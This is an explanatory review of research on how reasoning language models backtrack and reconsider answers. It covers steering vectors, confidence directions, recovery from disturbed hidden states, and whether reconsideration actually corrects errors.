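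The researchers scaled the first layer's contribution up and down to check that the second layer responds to it. The larger they made the contribution, the more strongly the second layer opposed it. Models learn this pattern during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several possible readings of a token and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this.

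These reversals differ from backtracking. They happen several times on nearly every token, whether or not the model has made a mistake. In Llama-3.1-8B, which is not a reasoning model, a line break set off an average of 12.4 reversals and the word "sustainability" set off 7.6. The reversals end before the model picks its next token, so there is no written answer to revise, and the study doesn't connect them with right or wrong answers.

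### Most reconsidered answers stay the same

Cheng and colleagues counted how often three open reasoning models, each with 32 billion weights, changed their answers within a response. The questions came from five collections in mathematics, science and general knowledge. They defined an answer proposal as a sentence that gives an answer and could plausibly end the reasoning. A sentence that only expresses doubt about whether the answer is right doesn't count.

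| | Only one answer proposed | Average proposals in those responses | Two answers | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 84.4% | 8.6 | 11.7% | 3.8% |
| Qwen 3 | 89.3% | 6.0 | 8.0% | 2.7% |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 4.7 | 9.3% | 3.1% |

In most responses, the models reached one answer and then repeated it several times before stopping. *First Try Matters* found much the same in eight reasoning models on mathematics. When a model went from one candidate answer to the next, it kept the same answer over 90% of the time, and in most cases it replaced a wrong answer with a right one less than 2% of the time. The text after the first candidate took up 17% to 48% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five failed answers by checking them afterwards, and all five corrections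 were to the formatting.

These counts start at the first proposed answer, so they exclude mistakes that a model catches in its working before it reaches an answer. This earlier backtracking can look identical in the text to re-checking an answer. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes uses of "wait" before and after a jump in the probability of the answer. Before the jump, the model is typically extending or rethinking its working, and after the jump it is re-checking.

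Rechecking may still be useful in training. *First Try Matters* trained two models on responses that all reached the right answer but contained different amounts of rechecking, with the total number of tokens held equal. Training on the responses with the most rechecking, rather than the least, raised final accuracy by about 4 points. Nearly all of that gain came from better first answers, and corrections after the first answer added only 0.3 points.

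### A direction that the base model already has

A base model, which has only learned to predict text, rarely backtracks. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked whether reasoning training creates the behaviour from nothing. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training Llama-3.1-8B on R1's output.

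The reasoning model wrote 300 responses, and GPT-4o marked where the reasoning model backtracked. The researchers then ran both models on these texts. They computed a steering vector for each model by taking its average hidden state shortly before a backtrack and subtracting its overall average. The vectors worked best when taken from layer 10, 8 to 13 tokens before the backtrack, which is usually around the start of the previous sentence.

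Both vectors made the reasoning model backtrack more, and the one from the base model worked about as well as the other. Neither made the base model backtrack more. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. The base model therefore seems to represent something about the passages that lead up to a backtrack, and later training seems to have connected this representation to writing "wait".

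The researchers compared the base model's vector with five other ways of disturbing the hidden states:

- adding the average hidden state
- adding random noise
- amplifying the hidden state itself
- adding a vector from passages of deduction
- adding a vector from passages that set up the problem

The backtracking vector had a much larger effect than any of these. But noise had some effect too, and the text stayed coherent, which suggests that a reasoning model may respond to many kinds of disturbance by reconsidering. Ward and colleagues also found that their vector doesn't simply raise the logits of "wait" and "but", so later layers must do further processing to produce those words.

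The evidence from the base model's vector has limits. The base model was reading text that a reasoning model had written, including earlier uses of "wait", so its hidden states may partly reflect how such text tends to continue. The main measure was the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm", which is only a rough guide to real reconsideration. The vector is also a poor probe for backtracking, because it is present through much of the text and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Ward and colleagues think it is one of several signals that work together. They studied only one reasoning model.

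Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, found more of these signals in the same model. They trained a network to break the model's hidden states into 32,768 features, which are directions that often have a recognisable meaning. They picked the 50 features that most raised the probability of "wait" and the 50 that most lowered it. On one test question, boosting different features made the model start over, express uncertainty or wrap up its answer. Boosting some features only made it write "wait" over and over.

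They also boosted four of the features, one at a time, on 100 competition problems. Each boost changed the pattern of reasoning and made responses longer, by 21 to 45% at the median, but didn't make them more likely to be right. Accuracy stayed within 3 points of its 81% baseline for three of the features and fell to 61% for the fourth.

### Confidence and the decision to stop

Cheng and colleagues hypothesized that a reasoning model keeps checking until it is confident enough to stop. To measure this confidence, they added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" after each proposed answer and calculated the expected number from the probabilities of the digits.

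The model's stated confidence only weakly predicted whether it was about to stop. The rank correlation was 0.15 across all proposals and 0.22 within a response. A perfect predictor would reach only about 0.59, because most proposals aren't the last one in their response, but 0.15 is still low compared with that maximum.

They then computed a confidence direction in the hidden states by subtracting the average state for 100 low-confidence proposals from the average for 100 high-confidence ones. For comparison, they computed a commitment direction in the same way from final and earlier proposals. They added or subtracted each direction and measured both the probability of a backtracking word right after a proposal and the model's stated confidence. The table gives the difference between adding and subtracting the best-performing version of each direction.

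| | Backtracking probability, confidence direction | Backtracking probability, commitment direction | Stated confidence, confidence direction | Stated confidence, commitment direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 0.585 | 0.556 | 4.72 | 1.08 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.645 | 0.641 | 4.29 | 1.22 |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 | 0.744 | 0.814 | 6.09 | 0.56 |

The confidence direction controlled backtracking about as well as a direction built for that purpose. In all three models, raising confidence reduced backtracking and lowering confidence increased it, so the effect is unlikely to be the kind of general disturbance that Ward and colleagues saw with noise.

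The reverse transfer mostly failed. When the researchers pushed confidence down, the commitment direction had only 6 to 19% of the confidence direction's effect. It had 31 to 59% when they pushed confidence up, but many answers were already near the top of the scale, so the confidence direction had little room to raise them further.

One explanation for the asymmetry is that confidence comes earlier in the computation. The confidence and commitment directions are almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028 around the layers where the confidence direction works best. When Cheng and colleagues translated the directions into vocabulary, one end of the commitment direction matched words such as "However" and "But". The confidence direction in Olmo 3 ran from words like "questionable" to words like "flawless". The model's rating of its answer could well influence the next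 word, but a direction that mainly selects the next word would have little influence on that rating.

Steering also changed whole responses. When the researchers pushed confidence up at every token after a mid-response proposal, the models wrote 1,323 fewer tokens and made 4.2 fewer proposals on average, while pushing it down led to 2,511 more tokens and 4.8 more proposals. Accuracy hardly changed, partly because the researchers chose steering strengths that kept it near its starting value. A large loss would have been surprising anyway, because if a model has settled on an answer and would only repeat it, stopping early doesn't change the answer.

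Steering from the start of a response is riskier, because the model may become too sure of a bad approach. Weak steering shortened responses by 8 to 20% and lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Olmo 3 fell from 80.8% to 75.8% on a set of competition problems, but that is a difference of only six responses out of 120 and could be due to chance. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering restored most of the lost accuracy but eliminated between half and two thirds of the reduction in length.

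Cheng and colleagues also compared steering with changes to the text. When they inserted a sentence that confidently restated the answer, the models finished their reasoning soon afterwards more often than they did under steering. In two of the three models, however, a neutral restatement had more than half as much effect as the confident one, so some of the benefit must come from repeating the answer, regardless of how confidently it is stated.

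These results don't establish that models use the confidence direction in ordinary reasoning. Without steering, the correlation between a proposal's position along the direction and stopping was 0.49 in Olmo 3, 0.64 in Qwen 3, and zero in the distilled model, even though steering worked just as well in the distilled model. The models also sometimes stopped in apparent resignation, remarking on how much time they had spent. The natural next test would be to remove the direction during ordinary responses.

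In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion weights and gpt-oss with 120 billion. They trained probes to predict a model's final answer from the hidden states of a partial response. On easier exam questions, the probes could often predict the final answer long before the text revealed it. This means much of the written deliberation came after the model had effectively decided. Backtracking, however, occurred almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot during the response.

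That is some evidence that words like "wait" are connected to what happens inside the model. The words and the shifts tend to occur in the same responses, but the researchers got inconsistent results on whether they occur at the same point in a response. A hard question could easily produce both.

### Recovering from disturbed hidden states

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) caused a model's mistakes deliberately, whereas the studies discussed so far observe a model that may or may not be making one. They asked Llama-3.3-70B, which isn't a reasoning model, to explain things like how to calculate a probability. While it answered, they boosted a feature unrelated to the question in its hidden states at every token, strongly enough to lower the average score of its first attempts to about 30 out of 100.

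In one trial, researchers boosted a feature for body positions. The model began its explanation of probability with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. A separate model scored the first attempt 0 and the new one 75. The new explanation still included a stray reference to a law of optics, because the feature was still being boosted.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 trials, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8% of trials, so about half of the restarts helped. Four smaller models restarted and improved in less than 1% of trials. The researchers saw no restarts in 7,892 trials without the disturbance. They counted only explicit restarts, so they would have missed a model that drifted back to the subject without restarting.

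To find features involved in restarting, researchers paired questions with either their own answers or answers to other questions, and found 26 features that differed between the two. Switching these off reduced restarts by about a quarter, from 7.4% to 5.5%. Switching off random features with similar activity did not reduce successful restarts, which went from 3.8% to 4.2%. The 26 features therefore contribute to restarting, but most restarts still happened with them switched off. The features are also mixed, with about half more active when the text is on topic.

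An instruction had a much larger effect. When the researchers told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7%. The share of restarts that led to a better attempt stayed about the same, at 47% compared with 51%. Training the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on examples of corrections had a similar result, with more restarts and no improvement in how often they worked. (The researchers tried only one way of training it.)

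A model can correct itself without detecting a disturbance in its own hidden states. In a control experiment, McKenzie and colleagues gave an undisturbed copy of the model the off-topic openings that the disturbed model had written, as the start of the copy's own response. The copy restarted in 7.0 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for the disturbed model in the matched comparison. About 95% of the copy's restarts succeeded, compared with about half of the disturbed model's. The copy's hidden states contained no artificial disturbance, so the off-topic text alone must have prompted it to restart. The 26 features could work in the same way, by responding to text that doesn't fit the question.

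The control doesn't explain how the disturbed model then stays on topic. The researchers used a simpler relevance score to test whether earlier on-topic text also helps with this. The disturbed model's output scored 8.7 with no helpful text before it and 30.4 after an on-topic passage from an undisturbed model. Text it wrote after its own restarts scored 54.5. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text accounts for roughly half of the recovery and that the rest needs another explanation.

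The comparison may exaggerate the remaining gap because it uses 447 episodes of successful recovery, which the study defines as restarts that score higher than the first attempt. The text that scored 54.5 was therefore selected partly for scoring well, while the continuations that scored 30.4 were not. A fairer test would include failed restarts, or generate several new continuations from the point of each restart.

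### Does backtracking repair errors?

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, argue that it seldom does. They used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. GPT-4o then searched over a million responses for shifts, meaning places where the model drops its approach and takes up another. This is stricter than counting "wait", and only about 6.3% of responses contained one.

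In the smallest model, responses with a shift were right 2.6% of the time and responses without one 16.4%. This pooled comparison is misleading, because about 83% of the responses with shifts were attempts at Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved. The results for each task look quite different:

| | Responses with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
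| Mathematics | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In crosswords, responses with shifts were more accurate, but the difference was not significant after the researchers controlled for the problem and the temperature. In mathematics, responses with shifts were less accurate, and the same controls reduced the gap from 18.4 points to 8.3. More than half of the apparent harm in mathematics therefore came from factors such as the difficulty of the problem.

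The remaining 8.3 points may not be harm either. A model probably shifts its approach more often when the current one is failing, so responses with a shift would tend to do worse even if the shift did no harm. To measure the effect of a shift, researchers would have to stop a response where the shift begins and continue it both with and without one.

The timing of backtracking also matters, since repeated backtracks late in a response suggest that it is wrong, while an early one does not. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) studied 6,000 responses from Qwen3-8B to 60 competition problems and scored each line for how strongly it backtracked. On the 2024 problems, the first moderate backtrack typically came about 2,000 words into right responses and 3,000 words into wrong ones. In the last twentieth of a response, 4 to 5% of lines in right responses were moderate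 backtracks, compared with 21 to 25% in wrong ones. Late backtracks in wrong responses also tended to come in clusters. Wrong responses may have more late backtracks simply because a model that still has no solution near the end keeps trying.

Prompting the models to reconsider worked better than waiting for them to do it spontaneously. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had the models answer every question again with an added instruction that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." In mathematics, the smallest model kept 77% of its right answers and fixed 23% of its wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 32.2% to 40.6%. In crosswords, its accuracy rose by only half a percentage point. Sampling another answer to the original prompt would not explain the gain in mathematics, though a neutral request to answer again might. The gains were larger on questions where the first response had been more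 uncertain, but spontaneous shifts were not reliably helpful even on those questions.

Planting an error in a model's working gives clearer evidence of whether the working affects the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that a model had solved, changed one step of its working, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. They counted how often it then reached a wrong answer.

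| | Gemma-2-9B | Distilled DeepSeek-R1, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 22.3% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40.9% | 16.8% |

Planted errors did more damage on tasks that were harder for Gemma. The reasoning model resisted them better on two of the three benchmarks, though the researchers filtered its responses differently. The figures for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, are probably too high. In a random sample of Gemma's continuations, human reviewers found that 24% followed the error to a wrong answer, compared with 44% under the automatic labels.

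On GSM8K, Gemma went on to the right answer without mentioning the altered step in 94.5% of cases, and it pointed out the error in only 1.6%. Counting uses of "wait" would miss nearly all of these recoveries. The recoveries also seem to conflict with Tsui's finding that ordinary models usually fail to fix planted GSM8K errors in their own turn, but the two tests differed. In Tsui's test the answer already looked complete, while Gemma still had steps left to work through, on problems it had solved before.

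Using a linear probe on Gemma's hidden states, Jia and Mu could partly predict whether an error would carry through to the answer (AUROC 0.78). Changing the outcome was much harder. Steering along a single direction had no effect, and steering along a combination of eight directions changed the outcome in 14 of the 57 cases where the model had followed the error.

The most favourable result comes from a model that writes no reasoning. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied Huginn-0125, which has 3.5 billion weights. The model can pass its hidden state through the same four layers many times before it answers. Its developers trained it with varying numbers of passes, so researchers can decode a proper answer after each one. When asked how starfish are classified, the model first leaned towards "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm".

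Cui and Ye gave the model 260 questions with four options each, in 25 different orders, and let it run for 30 passes. They counted a backtrack when one option led for at least three passes and a different option later led for at least three passes and became the final answer. The model backtracked in 32% of cases. In 72% of the backtracks, it abandoned the wrong option that was closest in meaning to the question, and in 52% it ended on the right answer.

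They report 34% higher accuracy in cases with backtracking. This is more likely a relative difference, with accuracy of roughly 52% in those cases and 39% in the others. If it meant 34 percentage points, the model would have been right only about 18% of the time without backtracking, which is worse than guessing.

This conflicts less with the studies of written reasoning than it seems to. Cui and Ye count only cases in which the answer changes, while most written backtracking leads back to the same answer. Huginn's early top answers also appear when it has done only a fraction of its computation, so "fish" may be a half-formed first answer, in which case the switch to "echinoderm" is part of answering the question for the first time.

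The study also doesn't report how many right answers the model lost by backtracking, a number that matters for any kind of self-correction. The model abandoned the closest wrong option in 72% of backtracks, the second closest in 22% and the least similar in 6%. These figures add up to 100%, so either the model never abandoned a right answer or the table excludes the cases in which it did.
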